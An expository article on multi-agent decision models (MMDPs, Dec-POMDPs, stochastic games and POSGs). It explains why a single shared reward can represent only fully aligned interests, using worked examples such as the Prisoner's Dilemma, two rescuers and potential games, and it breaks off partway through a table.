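# Shared-reward multi-agent decision models: why they represent only full cooperation, and what that leaves out of cooperative AI research

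## The models and the games behind them

Multi-agent decision models describe several agents that act over time in a common environment. An agent may be a robot, a program or a person. The model specifies only the actions open to each agent, how the environment responds, and the reward, a number that scores what happens. Two standard models, the multi-agent Markov decision process (MMDP) and the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), have a single reward function for the whole group, and every agent receives the full reward. This suits a team of robots with one owner and one job much better than it suits two negotiating programs whose owners want different things. Research on cooperation between AI systems has to deal with both situations, but a single reward limits which of them a researcher can model.

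Both models generalise an older single-agent model, so they are easiest to understand by starting with that model and adding one feature at a time.

### One agent

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. At each step, the agent sees the current state $s$, picks an action $a$ and receives the reward $R(s,a)$. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. A policy is a rule for picking actions. In the usual formulation, set out in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a policy's value is its expected sum of rewards, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest value. If the process may run forever, a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, which keeps the sum finite.

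*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of an agent in a corridor of three cells. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The agent earns 1 on entering the right-hand cell and nothing elsewhere, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. From the middle cell, the value $V$ of always walking right satisfies $V = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V$, which gives about 0.976. From the left-hand cell, the value is about 0.857, lower because the reward comes later.

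In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives an observation, such as a reading from an unreliable sensor, instead of seeing the state. Since one observation may reveal little, a good policy has to use the agent's history, which is everything it has done and observed so far. A lone agent can compress that history into a belief, a probability for each possible state, without losing any information it needs to act well. For example, if two locations start out equally likely and the sensor is right 85% of the time, two readings of "left" in a row raise the probability of "left" to about 97%. The agent can then store that probability and discard the readings.

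### Several agents, one reward

In *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, Boutilier (1996) asked how far single-agent methods of planning and learning carry over to groups, and proposed the multiagent Markov decision process (MMDP) as a general model for studying the question. He described MMDPs as a special class of cooperative games in which all agents share one utility function. Each agent $i$ has its own set of actions $A_i$, and the environment responds to the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, which lists every agent's action at that step. All agents see the full state $s$ and receive the same reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$.

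For a planner who controls every agent, an MMDP is an MDP whose actions are joint actions. Amato (2026) points out in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the solution is then trivial to divide among the agents, because each one can observe the state and carry out its own part of the best joint action. But when agents choose separately and several joint actions are equally good, they may fail to coordinate because they pick parts of different ones. Boutilier's paper is largely about conventions and learning methods that agents can use to settle on the same one.

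Seeing the full state is a strong assumption. *Transition-Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, by Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, describes a case where it fails. Two rovers on Mars each have their own list of sites to visit and no contact with each other until ground control is next in range. Neither rover knows how much battery or time the other has left. Yet each rover's best choice depends on the other, because photographs of both sides of a rock may be worth far more together than apart, while a second spectrometer reading of the same rock adds little. The reward is the value of the combined data to ground control, which is generally not the sum of two separate scores.

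The general model for such problems is the Dec-POMDP. Daniel Bernstein, Shlomo Zilberstein and Neil Immerman introduced it in a conference paper in 2000. The journal version, *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, followed in 2002 with Robert Givan as a further author. In Amato's notation, lightly simplified, it is a tuple

$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, \mathcal{H}, \gamma \rangle$$

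with the following parts:

- $I$ is a finite set of $n$ agents.
- $S$ is a finite set of states, with a probability distribution $b_0$ over the initial state.
- $A_i$ is the finite set of actions of agent $i$. One action from each agent makes a joint action $\mathbf{a}$.
- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that the state moves from $s$ to $s'$ when the agents take $\mathbf{a}$.
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the immediate reward, a single real number.
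- $O_i$ is the finite set of observations open to agent $i$. One observation for each agent makes a joint observation $\mathbf{o}$.
- $O(\mathbf{a}, s', \mathbf{o})$ is the probability that the agents receive $\mathbf{o}$ after $\mathbf{a}$ has led to $s'$.
- $\mathcal{H}$ is the horizon, the number of steps before the process ends.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which can equal 1 when the horizon is finite.

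Notation varies. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014), for example, uses $\vec{\Omega}$ for the observation sets and omits the horizon and discount factor from the tuple. The model is the same, and with only one agent it is again a POMDP.

At each step, all the agents act at once, the state changes, the team earns one reward, and each agent receives only its own observation. A local policy $\pi_i$ therefore chooses agent $i$'s action from its local history $h_i$, so that $\pi_i(h_i) = a_i$. This history lists the agent's own actions so far, each followed by the observation it led to. Some writers also include an initial observation at the start. A stochastic local policy instead gives a probability $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ for each action. The compression that helped the lone agent is no longer enough, because to predict what happens next, an agent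 needs to know what the others will do, and that depends on histories it has never seen.

A joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$ has one local policy for each agent. If the agents' histories together are $\mathbf{h}$, and $\mathbf{a} = \pi(\mathbf{h})$ is the joint action that the policies then produce, the value of the joint policy is

$$V^{\pi}(\mathbf{h}) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid \mathbf{h}, b_0)\Big[ R(s,\mathbf{a}) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\mathbf{a},s') \sum_{\mathbf{o}} O(\mathbf{a},s',\mathbf{o})\, V^{\pi}(\mathbf{h}\mathbf{a}\mathbf{o}) \Big].$$

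The outer sum averages over the states the team might be in. The brackets contain the immediate reward and the discounted future value, which is averaged over the next state and observations; $\mathbf{h}\mathbf{a}\mathbf{o}$ is the joint history extended by one step. At the horizon the value is zero. An optimal joint policy maximises $V^{\pi}(\mathbf{h}_0)$, the value at the empty history before anyone has acted. No agent knows $\mathbf{h}$ while it acts, so this is the value from the viewpoint of someone assessing the whole team. It has no index $i$ because the group has a single value, just as it has a single reward.

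Garrido-Merchán gives an example small enough to solve by hand. Two rescuers look for a victim who is equally likely to be behind the left door or the right one. Each gets a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8 and must then enter a door. The shared reward is 10 if both enter the victim's door, −10 if both enter the other, and a negative number if they split up. In this example, a local policy maps each signal to a door. Each rescuer has four such policies (follow the signal, do the opposite, always go left, always go right), so the pair has sixteen joint policies.

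Suppose the reward for splitting up is −2. If both rescuers follow their signals, both are right with probability 0.64, both are wrong with probability 0.04, and they split up with probability 0.32. The value is $6.4 - 0.4 - 0.64 = 5.36$, the highest of the sixteen joint policies. If the reward for splitting up is −20, the same policy is worth −0.4, and the rescuers do better to ignore their signals and always enter the same door, for a value of 0. Someone who saw both signals and could direct both rescuers would get 6 in either case. The rescuers have the same goal, but they get less than 6 because neither can see the other's signal.

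### A reward for each agent

The stochastic game, also called a Markov game, dates to Lloyd Shapley's work in 1953 and is older than both of these models. Its tuple is the same as the MMDP's, except that each agent has its own reward function $R_i$ instead of sharing the single function $R$. Every agent still sees the full state. Each agent's value $V_i^{\pi}$ is the expected discounted sum of its own rewards, and it depends on the joint policy because the other agents' actions affect both the state and the rewards.

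The same change to a Dec-POMDP gives a partially observable stochastic game (POSG):

$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, \{R_i\}, \{O_i\}, O, \mathcal{H}, \gamma \rangle.$$

A Dec-POMDP is a POSG in which $R_1 = R_2 = \dots = R_n$. In a simulator, the difference can be a single line of code that returns the same reward to every agent. The models in this section differ in two ways: what each agent observes and how many reward functions there are.

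| | One agent | Several agents, shared reward | Several agents, a reward for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state observed | MDP | MMDP | Stochastic game |
| Own observations only | POMDP | Dec-POMDP | POSG |

Every model in the table is a POSG, and each is a special case of the one to its right and of the one below it. An MMDP is a Dec-POMDP in which each agent observes the state, and it is also a stochastic game in which all agents have the same reward function. Dec-POMDPs and stochastic games do not contain each other, and Garrido-Merchán shows that their overlap is exactly the class of MMDPs.

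The term "POSG" covers every pattern of interests, from identical to opposed. Some papers use it only for competitive problems, which obscures the fact that POSGs include Dec-POMDPs. The broader usage is long-standing. *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein) presented an algorithm for POSGs in general and treated agents with the same payoffs as a special case. *Approximate Solutions for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Common Payoffs* (Emery-Montemerlo, Gordon and colleagues, 2004) used the term for teams of robots.

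### Kinds of interest

When each agent has its own reward, game theorists classify games by how those rewards relate to one another. They usually classify one-shot games, in which each agent acts once and receives a payoff. A one-shot game is a stochastic game with one state and one step, so the same terms apply to the larger models. The outcomes of a one-shot game are its joint actions. In a model that runs over time, each agent can instead compare joint policies by their value to that agent.

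In a common-interest game, all agents rank all outcomes in the same order. The simplest case is equal payoffs, but payoffs can differ as long as the ranking is the same. In a zero-sum game, the rewards always add to zero. With two agents, one agent's gain is the other's loss; with three, two can gain together while the third loses. In a mixed-motive game, which lies between these, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. "General-sum" means that there is no restriction on how the rewards are related, so strictly every game is general-sum. Many writers nonetheless use "general-sum" to mean "mixed-motive", and even Garrido-Merchán, whose formal definition is the unrestricted one, pairs the two terms in a glossary.

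Three one-shot games for two agents will serve as examples from here on. The row agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a mixed-motive game. Both agents do fairly well if they both cooperate, but each does even better by defecting while the other cooperates.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

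The Battle of the Sexes is also a mixed-motive game. Two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. The row agent prefers A and the column agent prefers B, but each would rather go to the place it likes less with the other than have them go to different places.

| Battle of the Sexes | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Matching Pennies is zero-sum. Each agent shows one side of a coin; the row agent wins if the sides match, and the column agent wins if they differ.

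| Matching Pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

### Best responses, equilibria and Pareto improvements

If the whole group shares a single value, the optimal joint policy is the one with the highest value. "Optimal" usually has no such obvious meaning when each agent has its own value, because the joint policy that is best for one agent may be poor for another. Game theory instead starts from what a single agent can do to improve its own value.

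A best response for agent $i$ is a policy $\pi_i$ that maximises the agent's value $V_i^{(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})}$ while the other agents' policies, $\pi_{-i}$, stay fixed. Finding one is a single-agent problem. If the other agents in a stochastic game follow fixed policies that depend only on the state, they are part of the environment from agent $i$'s perspective, and a best response is an optimal policy of the resulting MDP.

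A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent plays a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 for defecting and 2 for cooperating, and an agent facing a defector gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defecting is the best response in both cases, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

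The Battle of the Sexes has two equilibria without randomness, one where both agents choose A and one where both choose B. In a third, each agent chooses its own favourite with probability 2/3. Each then expects a payoff of 2/3 whichever action it takes, so neither has a reason to change. But they choose the same action only four times in nine, and each expects less than the payoff of 1 it would get if both chose the other agent's favourite.

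In Matching Pennies, no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would rather have shown the other side. The only equilibrium is for both agents to show each side with equal probability, which gives each an expected payoff of 0. This is why the definitions above allow stochastic policies. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite one-shot game has an equilibrium if agents may randomise, and Fink and Takahashi each published a corresponding result for discounted stochastic games in 1964. A Dec-POMDP is simpler because it always has an optimal joint policy in which no agent randomises, as Amato notes.

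An equilibrium can still be bad for every agent in it. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one agent better off and none worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement because it raises both payoffs from 1 to 2. But neither agent can make that change alone, and once both cooperate, each could gain 1 by defecting. Matching Pennies has no Pareto improvements, because whatever one agent gains the other loses. In the Battle of the Sexes, moving from different places to the same place is a Pareto improvement, whether they meet at A or B. Switching from one shared place to the other is not, so two agents who accept every Pareto improvement can still disagree about where to meet.

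## Why one reward rules out conflicts of interest

Two agents with a shared reward cannot disagree about where to meet, or about any other choice between joint policies. This follows from the definition of value, regardless of how capable the agents are, what they can observe or how they learn.

### One value, one ranking

Suppose every agent in a POSG has the same reward function $R$, and all of them share a discount factor, a horizon and an initial belief $b_0$. Agent $i$'s value for a joint policy $\pi$ is

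$$V_i^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\mathcal{H}-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) \,\Big|\, b_0, \pi\Big].$$

The initial belief, the joint policy and the transition and observation probabilities determine how likely each course of events is. In any one course of events, all agents receive the same rewards at the same steps and discount them by the same factor, so their totals are equal. Averaging these totals over the same probabilities gives $V_i^{\pi} = V_j^{\pi}$ for every pair of agents and every joint policy, so we can drop the index and write $V^{\pi}$. Two agents therefore can't rank $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in opposite orders, because $V^{\pi}$ would have to be both larger and smaller than $V^{\pi'}$.

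A single ranking makes "the best joint policy" well defined. With a finite horizon, each agent has finitely many local histories and actions, so there are finitely many deterministic joint policies, and at least one has the highest value. Randomising only averages over these policies, so it cannot do better. *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* (Chu and Halpern, 2018) makes this argument for games in which each agent sees one observation and acts once. The argument relies on a single ranking, so it does not apply when rewards differ. As *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (2024) points out, each player's objective then depends on the whole joint policy and the objectives may not align, so a POSG need not have a well-defined optimum.

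A best joint policy $\pi^*$ is also a Nash equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán gives a short proof. Suppose some agent $i$ could gain by switching from $\pi_i^*$ to $\pi_i'$ while the others kept to their policies. The agent's value is the team's value, so the new joint policy would have a higher $V$ than $\pi^*$, which contradicts the choice of $\pi^*$. The same reasoning shows that no group of agents can gain by switching together. The converse is false, because a common-interest game can have other equilibria that are worse for everyone.

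The two-rescuer example illustrates the proof. When the penalty for splitting up is 2, the best joint policy is for both rescuers to follow their signals, which gives a value of 5.36. If one rescuer instead always enters the left door, the value falls to 2. If one does the opposite of what the signal indicates, the value falls to −1.36. Both rescuers bear the full loss, whichever one makes the change.

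A shared reward also means that no agent loses by letting a central planner choose its policy. The planner picks the joint policy with the highest $V$, and each agent would have picked that policy or another of equal value. If the planner can also collect everyone's observations during the task, the agents do at least as well, and the rescuers' value rises from 5.36 to 6. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) suggests that agents facing several equally good equilibria agree on an ordering beforehand, so that they all play the same one. With a shared reward, no agent has a reason to object to any particular ordering. In the Battle of the Sexes, by contrast, the agents disagree about whether the planner should choose A or B, so each has a reason to care who the planner is.

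Whether a shared reward fits a situation depends on the agents' payoffs, which the physical task may not determine. Chu and Halpern's example is Free Flight, a plan by the US aviation authority to let pilots choose their own routes. Pilots who each want the best route for themselves play a game with separate payoffs. Pilots from one airline may instead want whatever is best for the airline, and in the extreme case they all have the airline's payoff. The aircraft, the weather and the possible routes are the same in both cases, but Chu and Halpern write that in the second, strategy matters little and coordination becomes crucial.

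### How far the rewards can differ

Rewards do not have to be identical for the agents to agree. Suppose agent $i$'s reward is $R_i = c_i R + k_i$, where $c_i$ is positive and $k_i$ is any constant. Then

$$V_i^{\pi} = c_i V^{\pi} + k_i \sum_{t=0}^{\mathcal{H}-1} \gamma^t.$$

The last term is the same for every joint policy, and multiplying by a positive number does not change an ordering. Two partners who split every profit 90 to 10 therefore agree about how to run the business. They would disagree about the split only if some joint policy could change it. If $c_i$ is negative, the ordering reverses, and the agent wants the opposite of what the others want.

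Adding a constant to an agent's reward at each step leaves its preferences unchanged only if the agents cannot affect how long the process lasts. Suppose a task gives a reward of 10 on completion and then ends, with a limit of 20 steps and no discounting. One joint policy finishes in 5 steps and another never finishes. An agent with the original reward gets 10 from the first and 0 from the second. An agent that receives an extra 1 per step gets 15 from the first and 20 from the second, so it prefers the policy that never finishes.

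Agents can also have conflicting interests when they rank the final outcomes in the same order. Suppose a project can end in failure, modest success or great success, worth 0, 1 and 10 to one agent and 0, 9 and 10 to another. The agents rank these outcomes identically, but they disagree when choosing between a policy that guarantees modest success and one that gives an even chance of great success or failure. The gamble is worth 5 to both, while the safe policy is worth 1 to the first agent and 9 to the second, so the first prefers the gamble and the second prefers the safe policy. A one-shot game with these payoffs is a common-interest game if its outcomes are certain, but the agents can disagree if the outcomes depend on chance. This problem does not arise when one agent's rewards are a positive rescaling of the other's, because rescaling preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between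 outcomes as well as their order.

Rescaling and constants are not quite the whole list. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found exactly when two reward functions order all policies of an MDP in the same way. They let the reward depend on the next state $s'$ as well as on the current state and action, and proved that the orderings match if and only if three changes, in any combination, turn one reward function into the other:

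- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state.
- Redistribution changes how the reward depends on the next state but leaves the expected reward for each state and action as it was.

Potential shaping works because the added terms cancel along the way. What one step adds for arriving in a state, the next step subtracts for leaving it. In a process that runs forever, with discounting, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and no policy can affect the initial state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts this as a shift of every policy's value by the same amount. Adding a constant $k$ is a special case, with $\Phi(s) = -k/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere. For tasks that end, *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*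 (2022) requires $\Phi$ to be zero in terminal states, which rules out the extra 1 per step in the example above. (A potential game, which the next section covers, uses "potential" in a different sense.)

The theorem is about a single decision-maker who can use any policy that depends only on the state, such as a planner who controls every agent in an MMDP. For separate agents with private observations, these changes still preserve agreement, but other pairs of rewards can agree too, because the agents have fewer policies to choose from. For example, suppose one agent earns 1 if a hidden fair coin shows heads and loses 1 if it shows tails, and the other agent's rewards are the reverse. If neither can learn anything about the coin before acting, every joint policy is worth 0 to both, so they agree on how to rank the policies even though their rewards are opposed.

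### Different discount factors and different beliefs

Agents with the same reward function can still have conflicting interests if they discount future rewards differently. Suppose two agents jointly own something they can sell now for a reward of 1 each, or in two steps for a reward of 2 each. One agent has a discount factor of 0.5, so it values waiting at $0.5^2 \times 2 = 0.5$ and prefers to sell now. The other has a discount factor of 0.9, so it values waiting at $0.9^2 \times 2 = 1.62$ and prefers to wait.

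Such a dispute can arise between any two agents with different discount factors. The agents here would also disagree about whether to take a reward of 1 now or 1.5 one step later, since the later reward is worth 0.75 to the impatient agent and 1.35 to the patient one. Different horizons have the same effect, because an agent whose involvement ends after the first step gains nothing by waiting for a later reward.

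Adding the two agents' values does not produce an ordinary shared-reward model either. The sum gives the reward at step $t$ a weight of $0.5^t + 0.9^t$, which is 2 at first, then 1.4, then 1.06. The second weight is 70% of the first, the third is about 76% of the second, and the ratio keeps climbing towards 90%. With a single discount factor, the ratio would be constant. Pitis (2023) proved a more general result in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. Under a set of axioms for combining objectives whose discount factors may differ, the combined reward must depend on the past as well as on the current state and action.

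Differences in initial belief can be just as divisive. Suppose the two rescuers get no signals but share the same rewards as before, with −2 for splitting up. Rescuer 1 thinks the victim is behind the left door with probability 0.8, while rescuer 2 puts the probability at 0.3. Each then values the joint actions as follows:

| Joint action | Value to rescuer 1 | Value to rescuer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go left | 6 | −4 |
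| Both go right | −6 | 4 |
| They split up | −2 | −2 |

Each rescuer would rather split up than follow the other to what looks like the wrong door. Whatever the other does, rescuer 1 does better by going left and rescuer 2 does better by going right, so the only equilibrium is to split up, for −2 each. If they tossed a coin and both went to the door it picked, each would expect 0. Like the agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they end up with an outcome both consider worse than an available alternative, even though they want exactly the same thing.

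The private signals in the original problem do not cause this kind of conflict. Rescuers who receive different signals also hold different beliefs, but they started from the same one. They could agree on a joint policy before the signals arrived, and they would agree again if they pooled their signals. Rescuers who start from different beliefs may still disagree after pooling. For example, one "left" and one "right" signal of equal accuracy cancel out, which leaves rescuer 1 at its starting belief of 0.8 and rescuer 2 at 0.3.

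Researchers have studied the same problem for a machine that acts for several people. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) starts from a theorem of John Harsanyi: if the people have the same initial beliefs, a policy that cannot be improved for one person without making another worse off maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. The paper shows that this fails when the initial beliefs differ. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) had already found that the machine must judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs and, over time, give more weight to the person whose beliefs better predict what it observes. Suppose such a machine acts for the two rescuers and receives two "left" signals, each 80% accurate. Rescuer 1's beliefs gave that pair a probability of 0.52 and rescuer 2's gave it 0.22, so rescuer 1's relative weight rises by a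 factor of about 2.4.

A standard Dec-POMDP excludes all of these cases by definition, because its tuple has one $\gamma$, one $\mathcal{H}$ and one $b_0$, just as it has one $R$.

### Enemies that are part of the environment

Many shared-reward problems nonetheless include an enemy. In the predator-prey problem in *Collaborative Agents*, a 2022 textbook chapter, a team of predators chases one prey across a grid of hexagonal cells. The model treats the prey as part of the environment's state rather than as an agent. The prey moves at random to a neighbouring cell that no predator occupies. It has no reward, so it loses nothing when it is caught.

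The same device works for any opponent whose behaviour follows a fixed rule. Suppose the opponent picks action $e$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi_e(e \mid s)$. Averaging over its actions gives the team a new transition function,

$$T'(s, \mathbf{a}, s') = \sum_{e} \pi_e(e \mid s)\, T(s, \mathbf{a}, e, s'),$$

and the same averaging applies to the reward. The opponent then disappears from the list of agents. With a single agent in place of the team, this is the best-response problem again, and Garrido-Merchán adds that the reduction still holds if an opponent has a finite memory, as long as the state includes that memory. So an opponent that is part of the environment can retaliate. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat copies the other agent's previous move, and one remembered move is enough to describe it. What such an opponent cannot do is change its rule because another rule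 would serve it better.

Matching Pennies shows what a model leaves out when the other agent has no reward of its own. If the column agent shows heads with a fixed probability of 0.7, the row agent earns 0.4 on average by showing heads and −0.4 by showing tails. The row agent therefore faces an ordinary one-agent decision, and its best action is heads. A column agent with its own reward would notice that the row agent always shows heads and switch to tails, and the row agent would then lose every round.

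The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a well-known benchmark of this kind, in which a team of learning agents fights enemy units in the video game StarCraft II. Its creators described the enemy as the game's built-in AI at the "very difficult" level, but tests in *SMAClite* (2023) cast doubt on this. The tests ran three SMAC scenarios at different difficulty levels, with the random seed fixed and the team acting at random. The enemy units behaved identically at every level, and the team's rewards matched to at least ten decimal places. After a further test with the AI opponent removed from the game, *SMAClite* concludes that the built-in AI almost certainly never gives the enemy units an order. The units follow one unchanging scripted command to advance on a fixed point and attack. A high score on such a scenario is evidence that a team can coordinate against that script, but weak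 evidence of how it would fare against an enemy that adapts.

In competitive self-play, the opponent adapts. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which one side keeps its policy fixed while the other learns to beat it, and then they swap roles. During each phase, the fixed side is part of the learner's environment, as above. Swapping roles brings the conflict back, and it requires a reward for each side.

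### What "cooperative" means

Amato calls a Dec-POMDP cooperative because its agents share a reward. In this sense, "cooperative" refers to the modeller's assumption about the reward, not to how the agents behave. Two rescuers who share a reward and always enter different doors are in a cooperative problem, although few people would call what they do cooperation. Murphy writes that a Dec-POMDP "can only capture cooperative behavior", which is true of the agents' interests, but their behavior may not be cooperative.

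Murphy also says that agents with a common reward may compete over a shared resource. Two robots that need the same charger get in each other's way. But if one charging order gives the team a higher value, both robots prefer it, so they have a scheduling problem rather than a conflict of interest.

Cooperation can also be an outcome that agents achieve or fail to achieve when their interests partly conflict. Examples are mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the cooperative behaviour that tit-for-tat can bring about between selfish agents. In games that run over many steps, there may be no single action that counts as cooperating. Garrido-Merchán describes research that applies the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to whole learned policies. The researchers train several policies, measure what each earns against the others, and check whether the resulting payoff table has the structure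 of a social dilemma. With a shared reward, both agents would have the same payoff in every cell, so neither could gain by defecting at the other's expense.

Cooperative game theory is the study of coalitional games, which specify how much each group of agents can obtain by working together. It covers which groups will form and how they will divide the proceeds. Suppose two agents can earn 1 each alone or 4 together. Both gain from working together if each gets more than 1, but a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other. With a shared reward, by contrast, every agent receives the full amount, so there is nothing to divide.

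## Writing conflicting rewards as one: sums, potentials and what each loses

Conflicting interests do not prevent anyone from writing down a shared reward. Given a game with a reward function for each agent, a modeller can always combine the functions into one, most simply by adding them, and let every agent receive the result. But the agents are then playing a different game. What the modeller loses depends on the method of combination, and the Prisoner's Dilemma shows two extremes:

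| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Only the column agent defects | 0, 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Only the row agent defects | 3, 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |

The sum of the two agents' rewards measures how well the pair does, but it omits each agent's individual incentives. The potential, defined below, preserves those incentives without measuring how well the pair does.

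### Adding the rewards

If both agents receive the sum of their rewards, an agent that switches from cooperating to defecting lowers its own reward by 1, whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation is then the best joint policy and the only equilibrium. In the original game, the same switch always raises the agent's reward by 1, so summing the rewards reverses each agent's incentive.

Garrido-Merchán uses the same example and calls the summed game "a different game with a different answer". Summing may still be the right engineering choice, he writes, but a designer should report it as a change to the problem, not as a faster way of solving it. A planner who controls both agents and cares equally about them has good reason to maximise the sum. If the agents have separate owners, a modeller who solves the summed game and reports that the agents cooperate has assumed that they do.

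*Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Su and Lu, 2024) nonetheless defines the goal of cooperative learning as the highest expected discounted sum of all the agents' rewards, and treats a shared reward as the special case in which those rewards are equal. The survey covers agents that learn without any information from one another, so they never see each other's rewards and cannot compute the sum. Jiang and colleagues accept that, with separate rewards, the problem becomes a general-sum game and the learning methods aim for a Nash equilibrium instead of the highest total. The sum can guide what the agents learn only if somebody collects the rewards and gives every agent the total.

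In the Battle of the Sexes, the sum is 3 if the two people meet, at either place, and 0 if they don't. This preserves their reason to meet but drops their disagreement about where. It also changes the mixed equilibrium, in which each person chooses their own favourite with probability 2/3 in the original game and 1/2 with the summed reward. In Matching Pennies, the sum is 0 for every outcome, so every joint policy is optimal.

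### One function for every individual incentive

A potential game is a game in which a single function $\Phi$ of the joint action records every agent's gain or loss from changing only its own action:

$$\Phi(a_i, a_{-i}) - \Phi(a_i', a_{-i}) = R_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - R_i(a_i', a_{-i})$$

for every agent $i$, every pair of its actions and every choice $a_{-i}$ by the others. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the standard account of these games in 1996. To find $\Phi$ for the Prisoner's Dilemma, set it to 0 at mutual cooperation. Each switch to defection gains the defector 1, so $\Phi$ has to rise by 1 for each agent that defects, which gives the last column of the table.

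If both agents receive $\Phi$ instead of their own payoffs, each still gains or loses exactly as much as before when it changes its own action. The equilibria are therefore the same, including any in which agents randomise, so this shared reward correctly predicts where self-interested agents can settle. The agents will also reach an equilibrium if they change their actions one at a time, making only changes that benefit themselves. As Garrido-Merchán explains, every such change raises $\Phi$, which cannot keep rising because it has finitely many values.

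The same function is a poor guide to what the agents should do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is highest at mutual defection, and moving there from mutual cooperation raises $\Phi$ by 2 while each agent loses 1. The sum and the potential add up to 4 in every row of the table, so a team that maximises one minimises the other.

What the potential leaves out is easy to isolate. In any potential game, each agent's reward is

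$$R_i(\mathbf{a}) = \Phi(\mathbf{a}) + u_i(a_{-i}),$$

where $u_i$ depends only on what the other agents do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, $u_i$ is 2 if the other agent cooperates and −1 if it defects. An agent cannot influence this term by changing its own action, so the term never affects its best response. It does affect how well off the agent is, and it contains everything the agent has to gain from the other's cooperation. Two agents that both defect would each gain 1 by switching together, which no function of individual incentives has to reflect.

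In the Battle of the Sexes, the potential is 2 at either meeting place, so, like the sum, it does not show who prefers which. Unlike the sum, it distinguishes between the two ways of failing to meet, although both pay each person 0. It is 1 when each goes to their own favourite and 0 when each goes to the other's, because either person would gain more by moving in the second case.

A potential can also be higher at one equilibrium than at another that every agent prefers. Suppose two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A hare is worth 3 to whoever hunts it. A stag is worth 4 to each hunter if both hunt it, but a hunter who tries alone gets nothing. The game has two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare, and both hunters prefer the first. The potential is 1 when both hunt stag, 0 when they choose differently and 3 when both hunt hare, so a shared-reward method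 that maximised it would have both hunt hare.

Matching Pennies has no potential at all. Start with both coins showing heads, where the column agent loses:

1. The column agent switches to tails and gains 2.
2. The row agent, now losing, switches to tails and gains 2.
3. The column agent switches back to heads and gains 2.
4. The row agent switches back to heads and gains 2.

Both coins show heads again, so a potential would have to be 8 higher than its starting value and also equal to it, which is impossible.

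The potential is sometimes the right joint reward because the terms it leaves out are only bookkeeping. Garrido-Merchán describes difference rewards, which engineers use to show each member of a team how much it contributed. Each agent receives the team's reward minus what the team would have earned if that agent had taken some default action and the others had acted as they did. The subtracted amount doesn't depend on the agent's own choice, so the team's reward is a potential for the resulting game. The agents' reward functions now differ, but the game has the same equilibria as the original team game. If a subtracted amount goes up, nobody is worse off in any sense the designer cares about. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the term the potential leaves out is part of what each agent wants.

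### Splitting a game into parts

If neither function is enough alone, a modeller might split the game into a shared part and a conflicting part. For two agents, this takes one line of algebra. Let $A$ be the table of the row agent's payoffs and $B$ the column agent's. Then

$$A = \frac{A+B}{2} + \frac{A-B}{2}, \qquad B = \frac{A+B}{2} - \frac{A-B}{2}.$$

The first part is a team game in which both agents receive the average payoff. In the second, whatever one agent gains the other loses. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the parts are as follows, with the row agent's payoff first in the zero-sum part:

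| Outcome | Team part, to each agent | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 0, 0 |
| Only the column agent defects | 1.5 | −1.5, 1.5 |
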